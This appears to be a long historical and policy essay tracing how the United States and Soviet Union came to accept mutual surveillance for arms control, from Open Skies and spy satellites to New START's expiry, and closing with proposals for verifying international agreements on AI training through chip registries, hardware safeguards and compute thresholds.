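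Eisenhower had presented inspection as a way to reach reductions, and the Americans continued to propose some. In a 1957 memorandum, Stassen raised the possibility of cutting each army to 2.1 million men after the first reduction, and perhaps later to 1.7 million. He also proposed moving fissile material from weapons to peaceful use. If the two countries transferred a total of 200 kilograms, the Soviet Union would give up 94 and the United States 106.

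But these proposals no longer included abolition. After the December 1955 vote, Lodge had told Stassen that other governments would increasingly ask whether the United States favored prohibiting nuclear weapons even as an ultimate objective, and that Stassen's latest paper did not seem to contain an answer.

### General and complete disarmament

Abolition returned as a public goal in 1959. On 18 September Khrushchev proposed "general and complete disarmament" to the General Assembly, under which all states would disband their armies, navies and air forces within four years and keep only lightly armed police. Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, had offered a more cautious three-stage plan the day before. That November the Assembly asked governments to work toward the same goal, and five Western and five Communist states began talks in Geneva in March 1960. They argued about timetables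 and inspection, much as the Subcommittee had in 1955. On 27 June, eight weeks after Soviet forces shot down the U-2, the Communist delegations walked out.

The two governments came closer in September 1961, when John McCloy, for the United States, and Zorin agreed on eight principles for future negotiations. The principles included eliminating every means of delivering weapons of mass destruction. They also settled an old dispute in the West's favor by allowing each new stage to begin only after a review confirmed that governments had carried out the previous one and that any new inspection arrangements were ready.

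But Zorin would not agree to let inspectors check the weapons a country kept. If a government said it had 1,000 missiles and promised to destroy 300, his rule would let inspectors watch all 300 being destroyed but not find out whether 700 or 900 were left. The Soviet government called counting the remaining weapons "inspection over armaments", and it regarded inspection before disarmament as espionage.

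Clemens and Griffiths conclude that Moscow put forward its sweeping plans of 1957 to 1962 mainly for propaganda, and that the more serious talks concerned partial measures. They think Soviet negotiators had treated the comprehensive proposals of 1955 and early 1956 more seriously. Without access to Soviet records, they inferred this from how the delegates behaved, but the inference is reasonable. In his 1959 speech, Khrushchev listed five smaller measures, including an agreement to prevent surprise attack, in case the West was not ready for total disarmament.

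In September 1962 Gromyko suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union each keep a limited number of missiles until the end of the second stage, so that neither would be defenseless if the other had hidden some weapons. Under this proposal, known as the "nuclear umbrella", the plan to abolish nuclear weapons would rely on nuclear deterrence for most of its course.

### Stability becomes a doctrine

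If nobody could verify abolition, governments needed another reason to negotiate about weapons, and American specialists worked one out in 1960 and 1961. Before the Geneva talks of 1960, the State and Defense Departments asked Charles Coolidge to lead a joint study of disarmament policy. *Letter From Gates to Herter* contains a first response to Coolidge's report from Thomas Gates, the secretary of defense. The report advised against comprehensive plans in stages and recommended a few modest steps, including a European zone of inspection against surprise ground attack, much as Norstad wanted.

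Coolidge said that he had "reluctantly" concluded that the United States could not agree to eliminate nuclear weapons in the near future. Fewer than 100 hidden missiles with powerful warheads would put a disarmed United States at the mercy of the Soviet Union. He recommended what he called a stable balance of deterrence. Suppose each side protects its missiles so well that an attacker must use three to destroy one. An attacker with 1,800 missiles faces a defender with 1,000:

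1,800 ÷ 3 = 600 destroyed

1,000 − 600 = 400 left to retaliate

The attacker has a large lead but would still suffer frightful damage, so neither side has to match the other missile for missile, and both might stop building at some sensible number. Coolidge described this as a way to ban the bomb by removing the willingness to use it. Treaties could help later, such as by limiting the missile tests that improve accuracy. But he wanted the United States to protect its forces first, even if defense spending had to rise substantially.

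The report was poorly received. A note filed with Gates's letter called for a memorandum saying that the study had not followed its instructions and that the Defense Department disagreed with its conclusions. Coolidge had not entirely given up on abolition. His distant goal was a world under enforceable law in which no nation controlled weapons of mass destruction.

Similar ideas reached the public that autumn in *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal Daedalus guest-edited by the mathematician Donald Brennan. Gerald Holton, the journal's editor, wrote that nobody could have assembled papers of such range and quality a year earlier. In his foreword, the engineer Jerome Wiesner said that there had been little to read on the subject mainly because people had thought so little about it, rather than because of secrecy. The contributors disagreed considerably. Schelling wrote about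 measures to stabilize the arms competition, Wiesner wrote about comprehensive limits, and the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm made the case for unilateral disarmament.

In their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*, Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less violent, and less costly to prepare for. This became the standard definition. Destroying weapons could serve those aims, but so could replacing exposed bombers with a larger number of missiles in submarines.

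The 1958 conference on surprise attack connects this doctrine to Open Skies. Wiesner served on the American delegation's staff, and Wohlstetter advised the delegation. The new school adopted Eisenhower's concern with surprise attack but relied more on protected weapons than on aerial photography.

### Cause, accelerator or symptom?

It seems very unlikely that Open Skies caused the shift away from abolition. Without it, inspectors would still have had no way to find bombs made in earlier years, and American officials would still have wanted to escape the force ceilings.

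The speech may only have made visible a change that was going to happen anyway at about the same time. That fits the Soviet side fairly well, since Moscow had proposed the control posts and the test ban in May, but it fits the American side less well. According to Clemens and Griffiths, the policy review that began in March 1955 did not finish until November 1956. Eisenhower committed his government to putting inspection first sixteen months before his officials had settled their policy. It is also hard to see why Bulganin would have offered a zone for aerial photography if the Americans had not spent more than a year asking for it.

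The evidence best supports the view that Open Skies sped up the shift, mainly in American policy. The dates of the review suggest that the proposal shortened the argument in Washington by about a year, though the departments might have agreed sooner if the president had not already announced the policy.

### Who gained and who lost

Khrushchev had complained at the buffet in Geneva that Eisenhower's plan would let armaments increase. Critics of partial measures have made the same charge ever since, and the warhead totals seem to support it. The American figures below come from records the government released decades later, and the Soviet figures are outside estimates. All the figures are rounded.

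| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 2,400 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 |
| 1965 | 31,100 | 6,100 |

In ten years the American stockpile grew about thirteenfold and the Soviet one about thirtyfold. But more than half of the American increase came before 1960, when no treaty limited the two countries' nuclear weapons, so partial agreements can hardly have caused it. There is also little reason to think a comprehensive treaty was close enough to have stopped it.

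The halt in fissile material production that Stassen proposed in 1957 was a partial measure that might have slowed the growth of nuclear arsenals. It would not have stopped that growth at once, because his proposal still allowed existing weapons to be reworked into new ones. It would also have put Moscow at a disadvantage, since by 1960 the United States had nearly twelve times as many warheads and a halt would have made it very hard for the Soviet Union to catch up.

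The critics have a stronger case about the 1963 treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. According to Cameron's *What History Can Teach* (2020), Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, defended it to the Senate by arguing that it might increase American superiority, since the United States was better at underground testing. He privately told Adenauer that the United States and West Germany should keep expanding their forces. The treaty reduced radioactive fallout and made it harder for other states to develop a bomb, but the governments that signed it did not intend it to shrink their arsenals.

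The United States benefited from the change because it kept its nuclear weapons and overseas bases, which the Soviet plan of May 1955 would have taken away. The Soviet Union kept most of its secrecy and had time to build a force that could survive an attack. Britain and France lost the compromise their diplomats had spent a year working out, although both later built their own nuclear arsenals.

Countries without nuclear weapons gained less from the turn away from disarmament. In 1955 India asked the General Assembly for a suspension of nuclear tests, an armaments truce and a draft convention. The Assembly promised to take account of the first two and rejected the third. Cameron argues that the treaties of the 1960s helped prevent war partly by preserving the dominance of the two superpowers. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire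 them. In return, the nuclear powers promised to pursue negotiations on disarmament, but they set no date for completing it.

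## How did the superpowers come to accept being watched?

On 1 May 1960, two weeks before Eisenhower and Khrushchev were due to meet in Paris, a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane near Sverdlovsk. American officials assumed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was dead, and announced that a weather research plane had gone missing near Turkey. On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that Powers was alive and in Soviet custody. He blamed Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, which gave Eisenhower a chance to deny responsibility for the flights, but Eisenhower publicly accepted it on 11 May. In 1972 the two governments promised not to interfere with each other's spy satellites.

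### Eighteen passes over France

The Paris conference met on 16 May, with President Charles de Gaulle as host. Khrushchev read out a long denunciation of the overflights and demanded an apology. Eisenhower promised that American aircraft would not fly over the Soviet Union again, but he would not apologize, and Khrushchev refused to attend another session.

*General de Gaulle In Action* (1974), a memoir by an American officer who sat at the table, recounts how de Gaulle interrupted Khrushchev's speech to say that a new Soviet satellite had crossed France 18 times the day before without his permission. De Gaulle asked how he could know that it carried no cameras. Khrushchev raised his hands and said that God could see they were clean. When de Gaulle then asked how the Soviets had photographed the far side of the Moon, Khrushchev replied, "In that one I had cameras."

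The memoir appeared fourteen years later, and its author clearly enjoyed seeing Khrushchev caught out, so the dialogue may be embellished. In another American account, Khrushchev said that he was complaining about aircraft and that anyone was free to photograph the Soviet Union from a satellite. Either way, de Gaulle had found the weak point in the Soviet case, because a government whose own satellites crossed other countries could not easily object to foreign satellites crossing its territory.

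### Corona and the missile gap

The United States soon tested that claim with its secret Corona satellites, which took photographs on film and dropped the film back to earth in a capsule. An aircraft then tried to hook the capsule's parachute in midair. After a long run of failures, the Air Force caught the first capsule of Soviet pictures near Hawaii on 19 August 1960, the same day a Moscow court sentenced Powers to ten years' confinement.

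That one capsule covered about 4.3 million square kilometers of Soviet territory, more than all the U-2 flights together. The single-camera plane in the earlier example, which photographed 23,000 square kilometers per flight, would have needed about 187 flights to cover that area. The pictures were much coarser than a U-2's. They didn't show anything smaller than about 12 meters, so an interpreter could find an airfield but might not be able to tell which bombers were there. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, a sharper satellite called Gambit joined Corona in 1963, and Corona flew until May 1972.

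Corona's main early result was to disprove the "missile gap". During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy and other Democrats charged that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in ICBMs, and official estimates of the Soviet force in mid-1961 ran as high as 200 missiles. By September 1961 the satellites had covered most of the places where they could be, and intelligence analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. In October, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead.

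Khrushchev had reportedly feared that the Americans would be more likely to attack if they discovered how weak he was. They did not attack when they discovered it, but his fear had some basis. For a year or two, the photographs both calmed an American panic and made an American attack easier to plan. During the Berlin crisis that autumn, White House and Pentagon officials worked out how a small force of bombers might destroy the few Soviet bases by surprise. Cameron finds that Kennedy had concluded by 1963 that a first strike could no longer do much to limit the damage from Soviet retaliation.

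### Why Moscow put up with satellites

The Soviet government at first objected to reconnaissance satellites, and in 1962 its diplomats asked the United Nations to declare that gathering intelligence from orbit was incompatible with the peaceful use of space. The CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs* records that the UN committee's legal experts agreed on nothing of substance. In October 1963, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space* still described the Soviets as complaining bitterly of espionage, but by then Soviet delegates had stopped pressing for a ban. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but not cameras. According to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, governments generally accepted verification and early warning as peaceful uses of space.

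A gap in the law helped the superpowers accept being watched from space. A state owns the airspace above its territory, and a foreign military aircraft needs permission to enter it. An essay in War on the Rocks describes the U-2 spy plane as an attempt to get round this rule. But no treaty said where airspace ended and space began. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 without asking any country's permission, and no government formally protested. Unlike an aircraft, a satellite can't turn back at a border, so a rule against overflight in space would have ended Soviet space travel too.

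Soviet forces also had no good way to enforce such a rule. They had waited four years for a missile that could reach a U-2 at 21 kilometers, and Corona satellites flew at 160 kilometers or more, at nearly 8 kilometers a second. This changed in 1968, when the Soviet Union began testing a satellite that could approach another one and blow it up, and leaving American satellites alone became partly a choice.

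By then Moscow had its own reasons to protect reconnaissance satellites. Its Zenit satellites began returning film in 1962. Soviet officials could learn a lot about the United States from newspapers, but not how many missile silos were finished. They also had a growing quarrel with China, which was as closed to them as the Soviet Union was to the Americans.

American secrecy also mattered. A captured pilot had forced Khrushchev to respond, but a satellite left no wreckage to display, and Washington refused to admit that it had spy satellites. Documents in another National Security Archive collection show that some American officials wanted to disclose the program, even to the Soviet Union, because openness might remove the stigma of espionage. Secrecy prevailed, and this quiet approach, which nobody had tried with Open Skies, seems to have served both governments well.

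Satellite photographs were still just as useful for targeting. Refusing observation had kept the locations of Soviet airfields largely secret in 1955, at least for a while, but by 1965 it no longer protected anything because the Americans would have the pictures anyway. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement that allowed observation now gave away much less, because the other side already had most of the information. The Soviets were also putting their missiles into concrete silos and submarines, which an attacker could not destroy just by knowing where the base was.

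### What the 1972 agreements protected

At a summit in Moscow in May 1972, President Richard Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements known together as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two missile defense sites. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The limits for land-based launchers were about 1,050 for the United States and 1,620 for the Soviet Union.

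Both documents provided for verification by "national technical means", meaning a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors. The phrase let diplomats avoid mentioning spy satellites, which the American government did not officially admit to using until 1978. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or impede them through deliberate concealment. A government could not, for example, hide new missile silos under camouflage netting. But it did not have to change its existing building practices, so a shipyard that had always assembled submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

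SALT I limited launchers and not warheads because launchers were visible to satellites. An ICBM silo takes many months to dig, and the hole, the access road and the fence can all be seen from above. The missiles themselves are much easier to hide, and no photograph shows what is under a nose cone. The agreement came just as engineers were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. A country that replaces one warhead with three on each of 500 missiles adds 1,000 warheads without changing the number of silos visible from above.

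Cameron also attributes the omission to American leaders' desire for those warheads. Warheads were hard to see, but that difficulty also suited these leaders. Nixon's officials defended the treaty at home by pointing out that the United States would stay ahead in warheads even with fewer launchers. In 1970 the Americans had proposed a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, but tied it to on-site inspection that they had good reason to think Moscow would reject.

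American officials may also have trusted the satellites too much. A Space Review article on how satellites became a verification tool finds surprisingly little early doubt that they could verify compliance, and signs of overconfidence by the early 1970s. The engineers who built and ran them were more worried about what the satellites might miss.

Inspectors came later, in 1986, when the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign officers inspect military exercises on its territory. In 1987 it accepted inspectors at missile bases under a treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles. National technical means still supplied most of the information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, but from the 1980s treaties also required exchanges of data and visits to confirm the data. A list of forces that the other side could check on site was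 much closer to Eisenhower's "blueprint" than anything Moscow would have considered in 1955.

### Eisenhower's idea becomes a treaty

In May 1989 President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in a speech in Texas, partly to test whether the Soviet Union was really changing. According to Bell and Wier (2019), whose article *Open Skies Treaty* defends the agreement, Moscow balked again, and only the new Russian government accepted flights over its whole territory. Twenty-four states signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It came into force on 1 January 2002, and membership eventually reached 34.

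The treaty dealt with many of the questions that Eisenhower had left open:

| | Open Skies, 1955 | Treaty on Open Skies, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and the Soviet Union | NATO and former Warsaw Pact states, later joined by others |
| Number of flights | Never settled | An annual quota for each country |
| Cameras | No stated limit | Certified sensors that can tell a tank from a truck |
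| Pictures | Kept by the country that took them | Available to every member |
| Military blueprints | Exchanged along with the flights | Not included |

Each member had to accept a set number of flights over its territory each year and could make up to the same number over other members. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on Open Skies* gives quotas of 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and 12 for countries such as Germany and France. Members divided up the flights over each country, so the United States could not use all 42 of Russia's.

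An observing country gave at least 72 hours' notice before its aircraft arrived. The hosts then inspected the plane and its sensors, and the visitors handed over their flight plan at least 24 hours before takeoff. Officials from the host country flew with them. A suspicious host could insist on supplying the plane, which members called the taxi option. The host could change the route for flight safety but not to protect a military secret. The optical cameras were limited to a resolution of 30 centimeters, and the aircraft was not allowed to collect radio signals.

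The resolution limit did little to hide targets, since a camera that can distinguish a tank from a truck can also show a runway. Russia could accept this because American satellites had photographed the same runways for thirty years. The treaty most helped countries that had no satellites. Bell and Wier show that the flights also had two advantages over satellites, contrary to a later American complaint that they added nothing satellites could not do better. Because a satellite's orbit is predictable, the country below has three or four days to move things out of sight, but it gets only 24 hours' notice of an aircraft's route. Governments could also show treaty photographs to each other without revealing what their spy satellites could do. In early 2014, during Russia's intervention in Ukraine, the United States and its allies used more than ten flights to photograph Russian forces and shared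 the results.

By early 2019, members had made 1,426 flights. The United States and its allies made more than 500 of them over Russia. The Americans flew over Russia nearly three times as often as the Russians flew over the United States. In August 2017, a Russian Tupolev photographed Washington from low altitude, passing near the White House and the Pentagon.

### The two largest members leave

Most of the disputes concerned Russia's borders. The treaty forbids flights within 10 kilometers of the border of a state that is not a member. Russia applied this rule to Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that few countries besides Russia recognize as independent. In 2014, a Polish aircraft zigzagged over Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and disrupted civilian flights. Russia then limited treaty flights over the territory to 500 kilometers, and the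 United States responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and a missile defense base in Alaska. The dispute over Georgia kept members from agreeing on a schedule for 2018, so there were no regular flights that year.

Bell and Wier argued that none of this undermined the treaty's value to the United States. That was fair when they wrote it, but a more serious problem arose in September 2019, when Russia refused to let an American and Canadian flight observe a large military exercise. An exercise is among the best covers for preparing a surprise attack. Some Americans had also begun to have worries about the treaty that Soviet officials would have recognized. In 2016 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested that Russia might use its new digital cameras to get more from the pictures than the treaty intended. Bell and Wier answered that Russia could buy commercial satellite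 images and process those instead.

The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020, citing the Russian restrictions, and the United States left the treaty on 22 November. Russia then wanted the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their photographs of Russia to the United States. According to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, Russia demanded a legally binding guarantee in December, with a deadline of about ten days, and 16 European states refused. Russia withdrew in December 2021. Two months later it invaded Ukraine, although satellites had photographed the troops assembling for months and the American government had published warnings.

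The treaty still exists. The OSCE, a European security organization, lists 32 members in *Open Skies Consultative Commission* and hosts their representatives' monthly meetings in Vienna. The representatives review the flight quotas every year. Belarus is still a member, but nobody can any longer use the treaty to fly over Russia, which was the main reason most of the others joined.

### What is left after New START

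The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. To check this, inspectors could visit a base at short notice, choose a missile and count the covered objects on its front end. Each country could make up to 18 visits a year. The visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026), never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and stopped sending data, and the United States did the same in return.

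No inspectors from either country now visit the other's nuclear bases. The two governments still notify each other of missile launches, and they still have their satellites. The Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023) judged that each could probably count the other's missiles, launchers and bombers with fairly high confidence, but would become less sure of the number of deployed warheads. Figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* show why. The United States has 400 ICBMs with one warhead each, and about half could carry three:

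200 × 1 + 200 × 3 = 800 warheads.

The force would have doubled, and a Russian satellite would still see 400 silos.

The promise not to interfere with national technical means lapsed with New START. If an early-warning satellite goes blind, officials now have one less reason to assume a fault rather than an attack. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the treaty negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the range of intelligence estimates would widen without inspections and that military commanders would "probably ask for more stuff". Congress responded to uncertain intelligence in much the same way during the bomber gap.

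The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* recommends an interim agreement that would keep New START's limits, restore notifications and replace inspectors with satellite monitoring, which both sides would agree to make easier. Its precedent is the 1979 successor to SALT I, SALT II, which depended largely on national technical means. The plan should work well for launchers and bombers. It would be weaker on warheads for the reason just given, though cooperation from the country being watched might help.

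### Did visibility or parity make limits possible?

The order of events suggests that rivals limit their weapons only once they can check each other. At first, the United States photographed the Soviet Union from above without permission. In 1972, the two countries signed agreements that limited their weapons and protected the satellites used to check compliance. They accepted inspectors in the 1980s, and only later agreed to overflights, which Eisenhower had wanted to begin at once.

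Satellites had been counting missile sites for more than a decade before SALT I, but for most of that time Moscow did not want limits. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed freezing the number of strategic missiles and bombers, when the United States had several times as many as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet government refused. Cameron shows that Moscow put off serious talks until late in Johnson's presidency, when it had nearly caught up, and quotes the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that it then wanted to turn its growing power into "the coin of international diplomacy and prestige". Nixon also had political reasons to want an agreement. The Senate had approved money for his missile defenses by a single vote, the war in Vietnam was going badly, and he needed an achievement to show the voters.

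This is a strong objection, and it explains the date of SALT I much better than the satellites do, but it does less to explain how the agreement worked. The experts of 1958 had thought that inspectors could check a limit on missiles only with unrestricted access from the ground and the air, which no Soviet government was likely to grant. Satellites made that access unnecessary, at least for launchers. They also let each side know that it had reached rough parity. In 1960 Americans could not agree which side was ahead. Later, because American analysts could count the silos, Nixon could write to his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, that the Soviets had "closed the gap."

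The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, banned a whole class of weapons but had no verification system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. This is only one case, and the Soviets might have cheated under inspection too, but their violation makes it hard to argue that the two governments could simply have trusted each other once they were equal.

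Parity and satellites together were not enough to save New START either. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired without an agreement between the two governments. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks.

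China's position looks a lot like the Soviet one of 1964. American satellites can photograph its new missile silos, but in February 2026 its foreign ministry said that China would not join disarmament talks for now because its forces were nowhere near the American or Russian level. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi did not repeat in Shenzhen China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Trump told Fox News that same morning that he had asked the Chinese to stop building, and that they had asked in reply whether he would give up 2,000 weapons.

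## What could rival states see of each other's AI training and deployment?

An American satellite can photograph a Chinese data center as easily as a missile silo, but the picture does not show what the computers inside are doing. Some researchers who study agreements on AI think the United States and China could still learn to check on each other's AI work, much as the United States and the Soviet Union learned to check on each other's missiles.

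An AI model depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that developers produce by processing huge quantities of data on specialized chips. This computation is called a training run, and a large one can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Deployment means putting the finished model to use, whether publicly or inside a company or government. A rival might want to watch either activity to avoid a dangerous surprise, which is roughly why Eisenhower wanted to watch Soviet airfields.

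### A blueprint and an overflight for AI

Eisenhower's blueprint listed military forces and their locations. The equivalent for AI would be a declaration of data centers, chips and planned training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, proposes that anyone who owns or uses thousands of high-end AI chips should have to declare both the chips and what they do with them.

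A list of a state's chips is less sensitive than a full account of how they were used. A rival could use the list to choose bombing targets, as Khrushchev feared in 1955, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually told each other where their nuclear bases were. A full account of the chips' use would include the model's weights, training data and code. Sharing these would be like handing over the bomb designs that Eisenhower kept out of his blueprint, so Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors run tests on this material without being able to take it away.

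For AI, several kinds of checking would take the place of Open Skies overflights. Satellites can find large buildings and, with infrared cameras, detect the heat they give off. Electricity data can show how heavily a data center is being used, suppliers' records can show where the equipment went, and inspectors can count the chips. Cryptographic proofs can confirm certain facts about a computation without revealing the rest.

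Chips are the most useful thing to count, because electricity has too many other uses and an algorithm takes up hardly any space. In *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, Barnett (2026) notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips and that relatively few large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power. New chips are easier to track than those already sold.

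Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international registry of chip factories, chips and data centers. They would also attach a small security processor to each AI chip, and inspectors would examine one finished device in every thousand for tampering. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be:

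1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63 per cent.

With 5,000 such devices, the chance rises to more than 99 per cent. These random checks are much more likely to expose a large scheme than a small one, which suits a treaty about large training runs.

Aerial photographs of a bomber base showed most of what Eisenhower wanted to know in 1955. Satellite photographs of a data center are less useful because they show the roof and some cooling equipment but not what the computers inside are doing. Baker and colleagues treat satellite photographs as a supplement, along with supplier records, inspections for hidden sites and security cameras, because none of these could show on its own whether a government was complying.

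### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues break the problem into four questions: whether the developer did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the known data centers did anything else, and whether there are any undeclared data centers. A careful cheat would choose the kind of violation that inspectors were least likely to catch. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching each of three kinds of violation and a 30 per cent chance of catching the fourth, their chance of catching that cheat would be 30 per cent.

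The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which might eventually be enough on its own to answer all four questions. The table shows the state of each layer in July 2025.

| Layer | What it could show | What it could miss | Did it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data that each chip ran | Whatever a flawed or compromised chip failed to record | In limited versions, probably not secure enough |
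| Network taps | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Traffic that the tap cannot reach or read | Not in the form needed |
| Sensors outside the chips | Computing that the declared work does not explain | Amounts within the margin of error | Not as a working system |
| Whistleblower programs | Violations that employees know about and report | Work by a small and loyal group | Ready to set up |
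| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Consistent lies | Ready to set up |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites or projects, without the other side's help | Whatever the other side manages to protect | Yes |

Features inside chips would give the clearest view. One, secure boot, is meant to let a chip start only with approved software, which could keep a signed record of every job. Another, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data in a protected part of the chip, so that only the result comes out. The UK AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with the AI company Anthropic.

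The record of such features is discouraging. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security technologies made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware fault after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

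Separate devices avoid some of this trouble because engineers can add them to chips already in use. A network tap would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and analysts would compare it with what the declared job should have produced. A sensor would measure something simpler, such as electric power. Computers that both sides trusted would repeat random segments of the declared training run to check whether the results roughly matched. If the declared work explained only 70 per cent of the electricity, the inspectors would want to know what had used the rest.

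Both governments would worry that the devices were spying on them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own security processor. Every output would pass through both processors, and the equipment would lock if they disagreed.

The layers that rely on people need no new technology. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project on that scale would have many potential informants. The number of potential informants may fall as AI systems take over more of the research. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, if only to run the organization and maintain the buildings.

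National intelligence is the closest equivalent to the satellites of the 1960s, because it also needs nobody's permission. But Moscow could tolerate a camera in orbit more easily than any government can tolerate a foreign agent in its laboratory or a hacker in its network. In the 1972 agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and it is hard to imagine a treaty that made the same promise about hackers.

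One of the technical gaps has narrowed since the RAND paper. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a system that gives a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular response. Anthropic thinks such proofs could help to verify agreements on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reported that the software is open source but is a prototype with an overhead of 70 to 95 times. With that overhead, checking every response would be infeasible, though checking a sample might be possible. Each proof also covers only one response, so it can't establish that no other model is running in another building.

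### How much computing is enough?

Most proposals for monitoring AI measure a training run by the number of arithmetical operations it takes. The calculation is simple:

computation = chips × operations per second × utilization × time.

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that developers get in practice. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 per cent utilization for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

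100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

A hidden site with 1,000 of the same chips would need 100 times as long: 9,000 days, or about 25 years. Inspectors could therefore overlook many chips without missing a run of this size. Inspectors looking for hidden bombs in the 1950s would not have had that margin for error.

The margin shrinks as programmers find more efficient ways to train. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the slowest rate, the hidden site would need about 8 years instead of 25 after one year of progress, and 11 months after three. At the fastest, it would need 150 days after one year. Treaty drafters would have to keep lowering their threshold without knowing how fast, and each reduction would bring smaller, more ordinary data centers under inspection.

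Barnett wants governments to keep the option of stopping dangerous training altogether, and concludes that they would probably have to restrict some AI research as well. Such an agreement would be far more intrusive than one that covered only chips.

A training total can also mislead because many models now give better answers when they reason for longer during use. A government might gain a new ability by giving an existing model more computing time, with no new training run to declare. Developers are also learning to spread a single run over several sites, so inspectors have to add up the work done at each one, perhaps by different companies under different governments, before they know whether anyone has crossed the threshold.

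### Why deployment is harder to see

Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, but a few chips can run it once it is trained. The weights of the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An owner who deleted every copy of a model would have no way to prove this to a rival.

Anyone with an account, including a foreign government, can test a public AI product. The product reveals little about what its maker does privately, which could include disinformation campaigns, cyberattacks or unsafe research, to use Baker and colleagues' examples. Power measurements may help inspectors tell training from deployment, but not one kind of deployment from another. The effects of a secret deployment would eventually show in science, business or war, though perhaps too late to matter. Even then, outsiders might not know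 whether AI was the cause.

The use of AI to develop better AI may be the hardest to notice, because it first affects the company's next model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses an outside group's review of performance data for Anthropic's unreleased models. In his view, someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that ability had jumped once with no lasting change in the rate of progress, but the unreleased models made that argument untenable. A rival government that had carefully tested every public product could have made the same mistake.

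### Daley's case for warning

Monitoring training runs could still be useful if governments expected less from it. In the August essay *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers an agreement that would give warning of large training runs without limiting their size.

His test case is deliberately demanding. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of computation. A run above that amount would be illegal unless its owner declared it and accepted monitoring. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A technical secretariat under joint control would compare these records with inventories of chips and other evidence. If something looked wrong,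 it could ask for limited access to the site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

Daley calls warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap", where a cap is an agreed limit on how powerful AI systems may become. Under the weaker bargain, each side could keep building AI systems and would mainly lose the ability to surprise the other. Open Skies offered much the same bargain, since it would not have required either side to give up any bombers.

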